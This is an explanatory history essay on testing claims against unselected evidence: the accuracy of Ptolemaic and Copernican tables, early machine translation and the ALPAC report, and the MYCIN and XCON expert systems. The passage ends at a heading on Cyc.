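Astronomers usually calculated from tables based on a theory rather than from the *Almagest* itself. They used the tables to prepare *ephemerides*, which list the planets' positions day by day. Scholars working for King Alfonso X of Castile compiled the Alfonsine Tables from Ptolemy's theory in the thirteenth century. Erasmus Reinhold based his Prutenic Tables, published in 1551, on Copernicus's book, which had appeared eight years earlier. Kepler published the Rudolphine Tables in 1627.

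*"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution* (Gingerich, 1975) compares sixteenth-century ephemerides with modern calculations of where the planets had been. In ephemerides based on the Alfonsine Tables, the longitude of Mars was sometimes wrong by as much as 5 degrees, or ten times the width of the Moon. The Prutenic Tables, which were based on Copernicus's Sun-centered model, were still wrong about Mars by nearly 5 degrees in August 1593. An article in Physics Today (2011) shows that the error returned in 1625, since the pattern repeats every 32 years.

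Worst cases are only part of the record. Tycho often wrote down what both sets of tables predicted next to what he saw, and Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects these comparisons from his notebooks. For longitude, the count of which prediction came closer is as follows:

| Body | Comparisons | Ptolemy closer | Copernicus closer | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 73 | 54 | 15 | 4 |
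| Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Mercury | 32 | 11 | 20 | 1 |
| Venus | 30 | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Mars | 59 | 7 | 51 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 43 | 7 | 35 | 1 |
| Saturn | 46 | 16 | 30 | 0 |

Copernicus's predictions were clearly better for the three outer planets, sometimes by a very large margin. On December 10, 1591, the Ptolemaic prediction for Saturn was off by almost 3 degrees and the Copernican one by 4 arcminutes. But Ptolemy's predictions of latitude, the distance north or south of the Sun's yearly path, were closer in 84 of 132 comparisons for the same planets.

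These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because many of the comparisons fall within days or weeks of each other, when the errors hardly change. For Mars, 16 of the 59 come from 1591. Of the 16 Saturn comparisons in which Ptolemy was more accurate, 15 date from 1600, and in those the two predictions differed in accuracy by 5 arcminutes or less. Still, Copernicus's typical errors for the outer planets were smaller than Ptolemy's, so the common statement that Copernicus's system was no more accurate is true of the largest errors but not in general.

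Astronomers had an observational reason to prefer the Copernican tables, but this was not a purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory, contrary to what Inference concludes. The Ptolemaic and Copernican systems are so close geometrically that moving the center to the Sun does not by itself improve a forecast, as Gingerich explains in Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments*. Copernicus knew in 1503 that the old tables were wrong by a degree and a half for Saturn and two degrees for Mars, but he never gave this as a reason for his system. The tables probably improved mostly because of newer parameter values, which astronomers could also have put into Ptolemy's model. Tycho, who knew these comparisons better than anyone, never accepted that the Earth moves.

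Circles also caused only a small part of the 5-degree error in Mars. Kepler's refitted circles left an error of about 8 arcminutes as seen from the Sun. This could grow to nearly half a degree as seen from the Earth, because Mars at its closest is about three times nearer to the Earth than to the Sun. The rest of the error came from poor parameters and from treating the Earth's motion as uniform.

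Kepler's Rudolphine Tables were a great improvement. According to *A Kepler's note on secular inequalities* (2014), they agreed excellently with Tycho's data, which in most cases were accurate to about 2 arcminutes. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) calls his system nearly 100 times more accurate than its predecessors. That figure must describe something close to the worst cases, since the Copernican errors for Jupiter and Saturn in Tycho's notebooks are usually below one degree. Because Kepler had used Tycho's data himself, a better test came in November 1631, a year after his death, when Pierre Gassendi in Paris became the first person to see Mercury cross the face of the Sun, as Kepler had predicted.

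### The legend of the added epicycles

Popular histories say that Ptolemy's followers kept adding epicycles to repair his theory until it became too complex to sustain. In 1969 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stated that each planet had 40 to 60 epicycles by the thirteenth century. A more common version is that Copernicus replaced a system of 80 circles with one of 34. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that astronomy's complexity had been increasing far faster than its accuracy, and he called the result a crisis.

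Gingerich looked for the extra epicycles and could not find them. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables and found that they used Ptolemy's original model, with an eccentric, an equant and a single epicycle for each outer planet, and nearly all of Ptolemy's parameters. He then generated three centuries of daily positions from the tables and compared them with the ephemerides of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful forecaster of the early sixteenth century. The two sets agreed so closely that Stoeffler must have used the same unmodified model. If a better version with more epicycles had existed, he would surely have used it.

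Some astronomers did add circles, but they did so to get rid of the equant, which violated the principle of uniform circular motion. Ibn al-Shatir used small additional epicycles for this in fourteenth-century Damascus, and Copernicus later did much the same. By Gingerich's count, Ptolemy needed 15 circles for the longitudes of the Sun, Moon and planets, and Copernicus needed 18.

The correction makes epicycle astronomy a poor example of steady progress. Forecasts improved when Ptolemy introduced the equant, and again in the time of Tycho and Kepler. In the fourteen centuries between, astronomers in the Islamic world remeasured some quantities and debated the theory's principles, but European forecasters in 1500 were still using most of Ptolemy's numbers. Gingerich adds that almost no recorded observations survive from before 1450, so European astronomers had little basis for improving the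 model. The case is better described as a long success followed by a long standstill. It also doesn't support the idea that a false framework can be recognized by its growing complexity, because there was no unusual buildup of epicycles by 1500.

Copernicus also had an advantage that doesn't show up in a count of circles. In Ptolemy's model of an outer planet, the line from the center of the epicycle to the planet always points in the same direction as the line from the Earth to the Sun's average position. Ptolemy included this rule because the observations required it, but his theory would have allowed any other speed and starting position. For Mercury and Venus, the deferent follows the Sun, also without explanation. Copernicus explained all five coincidences, because in his system all five circles represent the Earth's orbit. He needed three more circles than Ptolemy, but two fewer independent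 numbers for each planet. His system also fixed the relative sizes of the orbits, which Ptolemy's theory of the planets' longitudes left undetermined.

This reduction in parameters was available in 1543, more than sixty years before Kepler published the ellipse, and it correctly favored the view that the planets circle the Sun. It could not show that the Earth also circles the Sun, because Tycho's system explains the same coincidences with the same number of parameters. In that system, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a stationary Earth.

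## Trying unselected material: machine translation from 1954 to 1966

On January 7, 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. The operator knew no Russian. Many American newspapers carried the story, along with predictions that computers would soon translate easily between languages. But the people who built the program had picked the sentences, and its dictionary contained only the words needed to translate them.

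Finding out whether such a program could translate Russian in general required testing it on unselected material. Over the next decade, translation programs repeatedly did well on prepared sentences and badly on other text.

### Six rules and 250 dictionary entries

The demonstration was a joint project of IBM and Georgetown University in Washington. Leon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials, led the Georgetown side. The linguist Paul Garvin devised the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. The historian Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that the dictionary had just 250 entries, with at most two English equivalents for each. Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, and about a dozen dealt with other subjects. No sentence was negative or a question, and none had more than one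 clause.

Many entries were parts of words, because Russian often uses an ending where English uses "of", "by" or "to". Each entry could have up to three number codes. The first code determined which of the six rules the program applied. The other two were labels the program could look for on neighboring entries when it had to choose a meaning or change the word order.

One sentence that reporters liked was *Velichina ugla opredelyaetsya otnosheniem dliny dugi k radiusu*. The program handled it piece by piece:

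| Russian | English choices | What the program did |
|---|---|---|
| velichina | magnitude | Copied the only choice |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Found code 222 on the next piece and took the second choice |
| -a | of / nothing | Found no code 23 just before, so took "of" and moved it in front: "of angle" |
| opredelyaetsya | is determined | Copied the only choice |
| otnosheni- | relation / the relation | Found code 25 on the next word and took the second choice |
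| -em | by | Moved it in front: "by the relation" |
| dlin-, -y | length, of | Moved "of" in front: "of length" |
| dug-, -i | arc, of | Moved "of" in front: "of arc" |
| k | to / for | Found code 221 on the next piece and took the first choice |
| radius- | radius | Copied the only choice |
| -u | to / nothing | Found code 23 on *k* and added nothing |

The result was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius." The program chose "angle" over "coal" from the word's ending alone, although the choice looks like a judgment about meaning. In this grammatical case, the Russian for "angle" is *ugla* and for "coal" is *uglya*.

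That rule would work in other sentences too, but some of the program's other rules would not. The verb *yavlyaetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose between them by a code on the word before it. Garvin gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" because, in the only sentence about Vladimir, he appears for work late in the morning. Garvin gave "law" the code for "constitutes". The program would therefore have printed "appears" even in a new sentence where Vladimir constitutes an important factor in something.

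The builders therefore had hundreds of codes to set and only about sixty sentences to fit. Garvin later defended the program as real, saying it could translate any other sentence of the same narrow types once someone added the words to the dictionary. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences, but he thinks the builders designed the codes for the other sentences, the ones that most impressed reporters, just for the occasion.

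Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flights, and said that no one could yet feed in a Russian book and get out an English one. He also forecast that in five years, perhaps three, computers might well be translating several languages in important fields. He guessed that about 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The Central Intelligence Agency soon began funding a full project at Georgetown, paying about $400,000 over the first three years and nearly $1.5 million later. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

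### A request for outside text

The field grew quickly. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, took the first research post in machine translation in 1951, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that the number of full-time researchers had risen from about three in 1952 to at least 200 in 1958, and annual spending from about $10,000 to $3 million. One group in Seattle was compiling a Russian-English dictionary of about 200,000 entries.

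These figures measured the size of the effort, not the quality of the translations. Bar-Hillel thought early success had misled people. Researchers had solved many problems quickly, but they were the easy ones, and the few left were very hard.

Bar-Hillel's survey contains a clear early statement of the test with unselected material. Ariadne Lukjanow's group at Georgetown claimed that it would soon have fully automatic, high-quality translation of Russian chemistry texts. Bar-Hillel described two ways to check this, neither of which the group had used. An outside agency could choose a large and varied set of texts from the field and compare the machine's translations with a qualified translator's. Or the group could publish its whole program, so that others could look for sentences it couldn't translate correctly.

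Bar-Hillel reported that at a recent demonstration, Lukjanow's group had mostly used texts for which it had prepared both the vocabulary and the sentence structures in advance. For one text it had prepared only the vocabulary, and the output was far from high quality and sometimes ungrammatical, with one or two serious errors. Bar-Hillel had not attended and relied on someone who had compared the output with the Russian. His account fits what happened in 1961, after Lukjanow had left Georgetown and started a company. At a conference in Teddington, England, her group showed excellent translations from the newspaper *Pravda* but refused to try any other Russian text. Hutchins concludes that this was plainly a deception.

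### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel also argued that no amount of work along existing lines would be enough. An appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), contains a short story in which a boy called Little John has lost his toy box and then finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Any reader of English knows at once that this one is a playpen, and a translator into most other languages has to know it too.

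Many researchers expected programs to settle such cases by looking at the surrounding words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, had argued that a word's meaning becomes unambiguous if one can see enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for an intelligent reader. The story doesn't give the pen's size, but the reader knows roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and concludes that the box could fit only in a playpen.

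The difficulty is plainer in a second pair of sentences, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". The pen is a writing tool in the first and an enclosure in the second. Both sentences contain exactly the same words, so a program that chooses a meaning by noting which words occur nearby has to give the same answer for both and will get one wrong.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in the sense that someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. They infer these facts when needed instead of storing them all. He wrote that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw such inferences in the situations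 where a person would.

Bar-Hillel also explained why researchers could feel close to success when they were not. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible translations, and a program narrows them down until only four words remain ambiguous, with three meanings each. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 translations. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities, but a random choice among the rest has only a 1 in 81 chance of being right. Bar-Hillel estimated that the best methods of the time still left at least five or six words ambiguous in an average scientific sentence. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four-fifths.

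The argument shows that translating even very simple sentences can require knowledge of the world, which the programs of 1960 did not have. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus soon used similar reasoning against artificial intelligence in general. But Bar-Hillel claimed more than he had shown. He wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could choose the right meaning of "pen", and in the main survey he called the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His main evidence was that nobody had yet proposed a workable method, which is weak evidence against methods people might invent later. He also assumed that people would have to write the encyclopedia. Yet elsewhere in the survey he said that only machines able to learn could ever translate consistently well, and such machines might acquire the knowledge by themselves.

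Bar-Hillel admitted that sentences like the one about the pen might be rare, perhaps absent from a whole scientific article, but he insisted that a program would need a human editor as long as they sometimes occurred. But in the survey he defined high quality as the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes. By that definition, a program could occasionally mistranslate a word like "pen" and still succeed.

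### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise the government agencies funding the research. The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (1966), defined machine translation as going from a machine-readable text to a useful translation without any human translating or editing. By this definition, nobody had yet achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and the committee saw no immediate prospect of it.

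Part of its evidence came from Georgetown. By 1962, eight years after the demonstration, the three to five years of Dostert's forecast had passed. That year the project tried to produce usable translations and had to resort to *post-editing*, in which a person corrects the computer's output. This took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation.

The committee also reported a reading test by the American Institutes for Research. Readers worked with the same Russian documents in three English versions, namely a human translation, the unedited output of the US Air Force's system, and that output after post-editing. The results below are relative to those for the human translation:

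| Field and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, unedited | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, unedited | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Machine output was clearly worse, even after a person had corrected it. It was still useful, since readers of the unedited version lost only 10% to 16% in accuracy.

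John Carroll, a psychologist on the committee, ran a second test. He took six English translations of a Russian book about machines and thought, three by people and three by computers, and drew 144 sentences at random from four passages. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated the sentences for clarity on a scale from 1 to 9. Each student saw only one version of each sentence and did not know who or what had produced it. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. On Carroll's scale, a 5 meant that a sentence's general idea became clear only after considerable study. Eighteen other raters, who read Russian well, ranked the translations in much the same way.

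Carroll's random sampling matters because sentence quality varied so much that some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones. A demonstration using hand-picked sentences from the same output could have made the computer look as good as a human translator.

Post-editing saved little time. The committee asked 23 translators to translate one passage and post-edit the machine translation of another, and on average they worked at 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. But the four fastest translators slowed from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 when they post-edited, while those who found post-editing easier than translating sped up from 6.5 to 8.6.

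The Air Force's machine translation system took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, or 44 days for an urgent one, mainly because of post-editing, production and waiting between steps. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that hired freelance translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. Post-edited machine translation cost the Air Force about $36 per thousand Russian words, not counting overhead. Its own translators cost $40, its contractors $33, and the Joint Publications Research Service about $22.

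Unedited output was much cheaper, at $7.63 per thousand words, but reading it took longer. The committee put the cost of the extra time at about 80 cents per reader, so the saving over the freelance service was:

saving = $21.60 − $7.63 − $0.80 × number of readers

The saving disappears once a translation has eighteen readers, and at one agency about 90% of the translations went to 175 readers each. The committee also found no shortage of human translators. The freelance service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

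### The old sentences read better

The report compared recent machine translations with output from ten years earlier. The committee printed passages that four systems had recently translated from a Russian article on space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, translated guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets" and left many words in Russian. The Air Force's system turned cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". Below these passages, the committee listed eleven sentences from the 1954 program, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and pointed out that the older output was more readable.

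Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw in the committee's method. The 1954 program was built for a small set of sentences, while the four later systems translated a general article that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still experimental. He is right that the comparison cannot show that the technology had become worse, but the committee did not quite claim that. It described the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected" and called such results "deceptively encouraging". Read that way, the comparison shows how much the builders' choice of sentences contributed to the impression the program made in 1954.

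It was an illustration rather than an experiment. An early draft, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing*, already contains the conclusion, with blanks left for recent examples and good early ones. The reading test and Carroll's ratings are much stronger evidence.

### Replies to the report

Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor and did not seem to justify their cost, although he puts American spending on the research at $12–13 million, not the committee's $20 million. He mainly objects that the committee considered only the needs of US government agencies and scientists reading Russian. English was already the main language of science, so these readers needed translation less than almost anyone. The finding that Washington had enough translators from Russian did not apply to Canada, which had to publish in English and French,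 or to the European Community, which had four official languages at the time.

The report also set a high standard of usefulness. Slocum (1985), in *Machine Translation*, distinguishes between translating to acquire information and translating to publish it. A scientist deciding whether a Russian article is worth reading closely can manage with clumsy English, but a manufacturer cannot publish a manual in it. Government agencies kept using the systems ALPAC had criticized because they had no other quick way to get information from Russian sources. US funding for new research nevertheless dwindled, and by late 1975 no government-funded project remained. Slocum adds that Bar-Hillel changed his mind in 1971 and accepted that users must decide what counts as high quality in each situation.

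Other developers succeeded by limiting what the program had to translate. According to Hutchins's *Machine Translation over Fifty Years*, a Montreal group built a system called Météo for Canadian weather forecasts, which use few words and simple sentences. It went into service in 1976. The Xerox Corporation restricted the vocabulary and grammar of its English manuals and then needed almost no post-editing. In both cases users wanted the selected material translated, so good results on it were progress toward their goal. But these results did not carry over to other kinds of text. When the Montreal group tried to repeat its success with aircraft manuals, the system could not handle their long strings of nouns, and the project ended in 1981.

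### Learning from translated text

Nearly all the programs of the 1950s and 1960s relied on dictionaries and rules that people wrote or revised by hand. The tests were evidence against that method, not against the goal of machine translation. The National Academy of Sciences committee conceded that a sudden success was possible, though very unlikely. Bar-Hillel was less careful to separate the method from the goal. He had warned researchers not to overrate the collection of statistics about language, but the method that eventually worked began with collecting them.

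Around 1990, when American funders wary of another ALPAC were beginning to demand shared benchmarks, a group at IBM built a system called Candide with almost no linguistic rules. It used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The program matched up corresponding passages and calculated how often each word in one language went with each word in the other. To translate a French sentence f, it looked for the English sentence e that made the following product as large as possible:

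P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability of e as a piece of English, and the second is the probability that f would be its French translation. Hutchins reports that nearly half of the translated phrases matched the parliamentary record exactly, gave the same sense in slightly different words, or were other acceptable translations. This surprised most researchers. But statistical systems of this kind considered only short runs of words at a time, so Bar-Hillel's objection about the inkstand still applied to them.

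In the mid-2010s researchers replaced these tables of probabilities with neural networks, which are large sets of connected units. A computer adjusts the strengths of the connections by training on examples. Google moved its public translation service to neural networks in 2016. The following year its researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in a paper about translation. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and recalculates the list based on the other words in the passage and their order. "Pen" can therefore get different numbers in the two inkstand sentences. A language model also trains on vast amounts of ordinary text by predicting the next word. Knowing the usual sizes of boxes and pens helps with this prediction, so the model can learn them without anyone having to write the encyclopedia.

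Current language models translate the story about Little John correctly and can explain why the pen must be a playpen. This is weak evidence of general ability, because textbooks have reprinted the sentence and its explanation for decades, and the models have almost certainly trained on them. Newly written pairs like the inkstand sentences are a fairer test, and current models usually get those right too.

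Current systems also do well on general text, which was the real difficulty in 1966. The committee had described the goal as English that is accurate, readable and eventually indistinguishable from an American scientist's writing. The best systems come close to that for an ordinary Russian scientific article without an editor. They are less reliable in languages with little written material to learn from, and people still check translations of contracts, drug labels and other texts in which a single wrong word could do harm.

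## Counting the cost of each gain: rule-based expert systems

Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to try to write down everything a machine would need to know about the world. In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University wrote down only what specialists know about a single subject. A few hundred rules were enough for a program, called an *expert system*, to give advice about as good as a specialist's. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than a billion dollars on AI, mainly because of expert systems.

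The core framework behind expert systems was the idea that intelligence consists largely of explicit knowledge, meaning facts and rules that a person can write down, plus a procedure for drawing inferences from it. If so, adding knowledge to a program should make it more intelligent, and expert systems did improve this way for years. But somebody had to write every rule and keep it current, so the amount of work each improvement took is a good indication of how far the method could go.

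### How an expert system reasons

The *knowledge base* of an expert system holds if-then rules about the subject, and the *inference engine* is a general procedure for applying them to a case. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed experts, wrote rules from their answers, ran the program on some cases and took its mistakes back to the experts.

Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford built MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for severe infections. Doctors often have to choose a drug before a laboratory has identified the bacterium, so most of MYCIN's roughly 500 rules supplied evidence, not proof. Each conclusion had a *certainty factor*, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). In the short example chain below, rules 2 and 3 paraphrase real MYCIN rules, and rule 1 is invented to connect them to a laboratory result.

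1. If the organism grew without air but not with it, it is anaerobic (0.8).
2. If the organism is rod-shaped, anaerobic and negative on the Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test), it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
3. If the infection began in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut, it is *Bacteroides* (0.7).

MYCIN worked backward from the question. To identify the organism, it searched for rules that name an organism and found rules 2 and 3. Rule 2 requires knowing whether the organism is anaerobic, so it searched for a rule that determines this and found rule 1. When no rule could supply a fact, MYCIN prompted the doctor for it.

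Suppose the doctor is certain of every answer. Rule 1 then gives "anaerobic" a certainty of 0.8. A rule with several conditions is only as certain as the weakest of them, so rule 2 gives *Bacteroides* 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Rule 3 gives it 0.7. When two rules support the same conclusion with certainties a and b, MYCIN combined them as follows:

combined certainty = a + b × (1 − a) = 0.48 + 0.7 × 0.52 ≈ 0.84

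The second rule closes 70% of the gap that the first one left. This makes sense only if the two rules rely on separate evidence, because otherwise the program counts the same clue twice. The certainty factors were also the experts' rough judgments, but when members of the project rounded them to a few coarse levels, the recommended drugs seldom changed. Most of MYCIN's skill was therefore in its rules, which helps answer a skeptic who might suspect that the builders had used the hundreds of certainty factors to tune the program to fit.

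### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

An earlier evaluation had been hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a blinded one. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written some of them.

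| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases accepted by most raters (out of 10) | Cases with a treatable organism left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

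MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The difference among the ten prescribers as a group was statistically significant, but that could easily be due to the low scores of the student and the resident. It is safer to conclude that MYCIN matched the specialists than that it beat them. No prescriber came near 100%, because the raters disagreed with one another. In all three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of the raters preferred a combination of drugs.

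MYCIN did well on meningitis cases that its builders had neither picked nor changed the program to handle. There were only ten cases, and a physician had chosen them to be varied and difficult, so they were not a random sample of meningitis patients. The program also started from a summary of each case, so people had already examined the patient, recognized possible meningitis and written down the findings. Yu and colleagues left open whether doctors would accept the program and how it would affect patients, and MYCIN never went into routine use.

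### XCON at Digital Equipment

Customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation could order a VAX computer with a wide choice of parts. Some orders contained incompatible parts, and others left out something essential. Technical editors checked each order by hand, which held up production, and Digital had failed several times to automate the job with ordinary programs. In *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account from Digital, Polit describes how the company turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who thought rules could do it. His program was first called R1 and later XCON.

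McDermott's *The Formative Years* reports that a typical system had about 90 components. XCON worked forward from the order. It looked for a rule whose conditions matched the partly finished configuration, carried out that rule's action (adding a missing cable, say) and looked again. McDermott's *R1* (1980) explains that XCON rarely had to search through alternatives because the rules contained enough knowledge of the parts to determine the next step.

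Getting that knowledge out of people was slow. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a secondary history, relates that an early version handled simple orders but failed on complicated ones. The experts could not list the exceptions when asked, but they noticed them at once in a faulty diagram. Edward Feigenbaum, who led Stanford's work on expert systems, called this difficulty the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. Before the factory adopted XCON, six experts spent an hour or two on each of 50 test orders, and the developers corrected the rules and reran the orders.

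Digital began using XCON regularly in January 1980. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. At that rate, between 1,600 and 4,000 orders were wrong, which a factory could tolerate if people checked the orders. Both this account and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Another widely repeated estimate is $40 million over six years, or less than $7 million a year.

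The program grew throughout. The figures below come from Polit, KubeDojo and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*.

| Date | Rules | Computers covered |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration version |
| 1980 | about 750 | VAX-11/780 |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | Three VAX models and a smaller machine, the PDP-11/23+ |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | All Digital systems sold in significant volume |
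| 1987 | 6,200 | Almost every Digital system |

### Where the cost rose

The effort that went into XCON has to be divided by the number of products it covered, which was also growing. The program's database described 420 components in 1980 and about 5,500 in November 1983, while the number of rules per component fell from about 1.8 to 0.6. By this measure, new coverage was taking less effort, so the table does not prove that each gain was harder than the last.

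The trouble was upkeep. Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the 6,200 rules changed every year. That is some 3,100 rules, or about twelve every working day, and four times as many as the whole program contained on delivery. Suppose that the maintainers can write or revise L rules a year, and that a fraction r of the existing N rules needs revision each year. Then

new rules per year = L − r × N

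and growth stops when N reaches L/r. With r at one half, a team that can handle 3,100 rules a year can keep 6,200 rules up to date and has no time to add any. To keep growing, Digital had to employ more maintainers or make each change easier. Changes were in fact becoming harder, presumably because a new rule could interfere with more of the old ones, and Digital developed a new programming language, RIME, in order to rewrite the system.

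Maintainers also took a long time to train. The first group at Digital were mostly engineers without AI expertise, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over the program. Digital later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *A History of AI*, a popular account, puts XCON's eventual technical staff at 59, though the source of that number is unclear. If each of them cost $100,000 a year, the total would be about $6 million. That is about a quarter of $25 million in savings, but nearly all of the lower estimate, unless that estimate already accounts for staff.

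Some of this upkeep does not count against the framework, because Digital kept changing its products and human editors would also have had to learn about the new ones. Rising maintenance costs are a clearer warning when the system gains no new abilities. Costs can also fall, as they have for reaching a given score on today's AI benchmarks. The available figures suggest that XCON's growth was becoming harder to sustain, but they do not show that it was no longer worth the expense.

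### Skill that stopped at the edge

A better reason for doubt is that XCON's skill did not carry over even to closely related tasks. Digital needed a separate expert system, XSEL, to help its sales staff choose the right parts for a customer, although this was close to what XCON did. Carnegie Mellon again did the early work, and Polit recalls that Digital had to train more people because XCON's maintainers had no time for a second program. Similarly, MYCIN began with blood infections, and its builders had to add knowledge and evaluate the program again before it could advise on meningitis.

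The inference engine carried over much better. The Stanford group took the medical rules out of MYCIN, kept the engine, and added new rules to build PUFF, a program that interpreted lung function tests. This supports the view that the engine was general and the skill was in the rules. It also means each new subject required a new round of interviews.

An expert system could give bad advice near the edge of its subject without any sign that it was wrong. The computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN, given a case of cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of dehydration first. MYCIN had no rules about what kills people or how fast. Any doctor would have noticed the omission, so the program was reasonably safe as long as a doctor read its advice.

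Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, help explain why the edge was so sharp. In the "middle road" they describe, a program relies on experts' stated knowledge and ready-made tactics, mostly without reasoning from first principles. A rule could link a symptom to a drug without the biology that made the link true, so the program had nothing to fall back on when a case did not fit. Programs that did reason from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems.

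None of this mattered much to Digital, which wanted to ship complete computers at lower cost, and XCON helped it do that well. Many AI researchers had the larger goal of general intelligence. Digital's savings were no evidence of progress toward that goal, because a company can earn money from a skill that never extends beyond one task. The savings were also weak evidence that expert systems would help other businesses. Time reports that for several years XCON was the only expert system in commercial use by which companies could judge the technology, so many of them invested because of one success in an unusually suitable task.

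### Dreyfus and Feigenbaum

Hubert Dreyfus took up Bar-Hillel's complaint about easy early successes and called the mistake the *first-step fallacy*. It is the assumption that more of the same work will solve the rest of a problem, when the rest may need a different approach. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the Moon. The monkey is higher up, and a taller tree would take it higher still, but climbing trees can't get it to the Moon.

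In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the brothers argued that beginners follow rules, whereas experts recognize a situation from long experience and respond without applying rules. An expert who has to state rules for an interviewer falls back on what beginners learn, so a program built from those rules should become competent but not expert.

MYCIN is an awkward case for Hubert Dreyfus's theory that rule-based programs can't match experts because they lack intuition. Dreyfus cited the outside specialists' acceptance of 70% of MYCIN's treatments as a sign that the program fell short of expertise, but by the same measure the Stanford faculty specialists averaged 44%. His argument about XCON was stronger. He regarded it as an exception because the technical editors, like the program, worked out configurations step by step and used little intuition.

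Feigenbaum answered pessimism about AI by arguing that earlier programs had lacked knowledge. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s had concentrated on general methods of reasoning, and their programs could solve puzzles but not much else. MYCIN's engine was simpler than many of these methods, but the program did far better at a difficult job because it contained a specialist's rules. Feigenbaum and his former student Douglas Lenat used the same argument to explain why expert systems failed abruptly outside their specialties. A person with an unfamiliar problem falls back on general knowledge, such as that people need water, but nobody had given expert systems this knowledge. Feigenbaum and Lenat therefore saw more knowledge as the remedy.

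The first-step fallacy is only a warning, since some first steps do lead to the goal. But the two sides did disagree about whether a program would stop failing at the edge of its domain once people had written down enough common sense, and that question could be tested.

### Cyc

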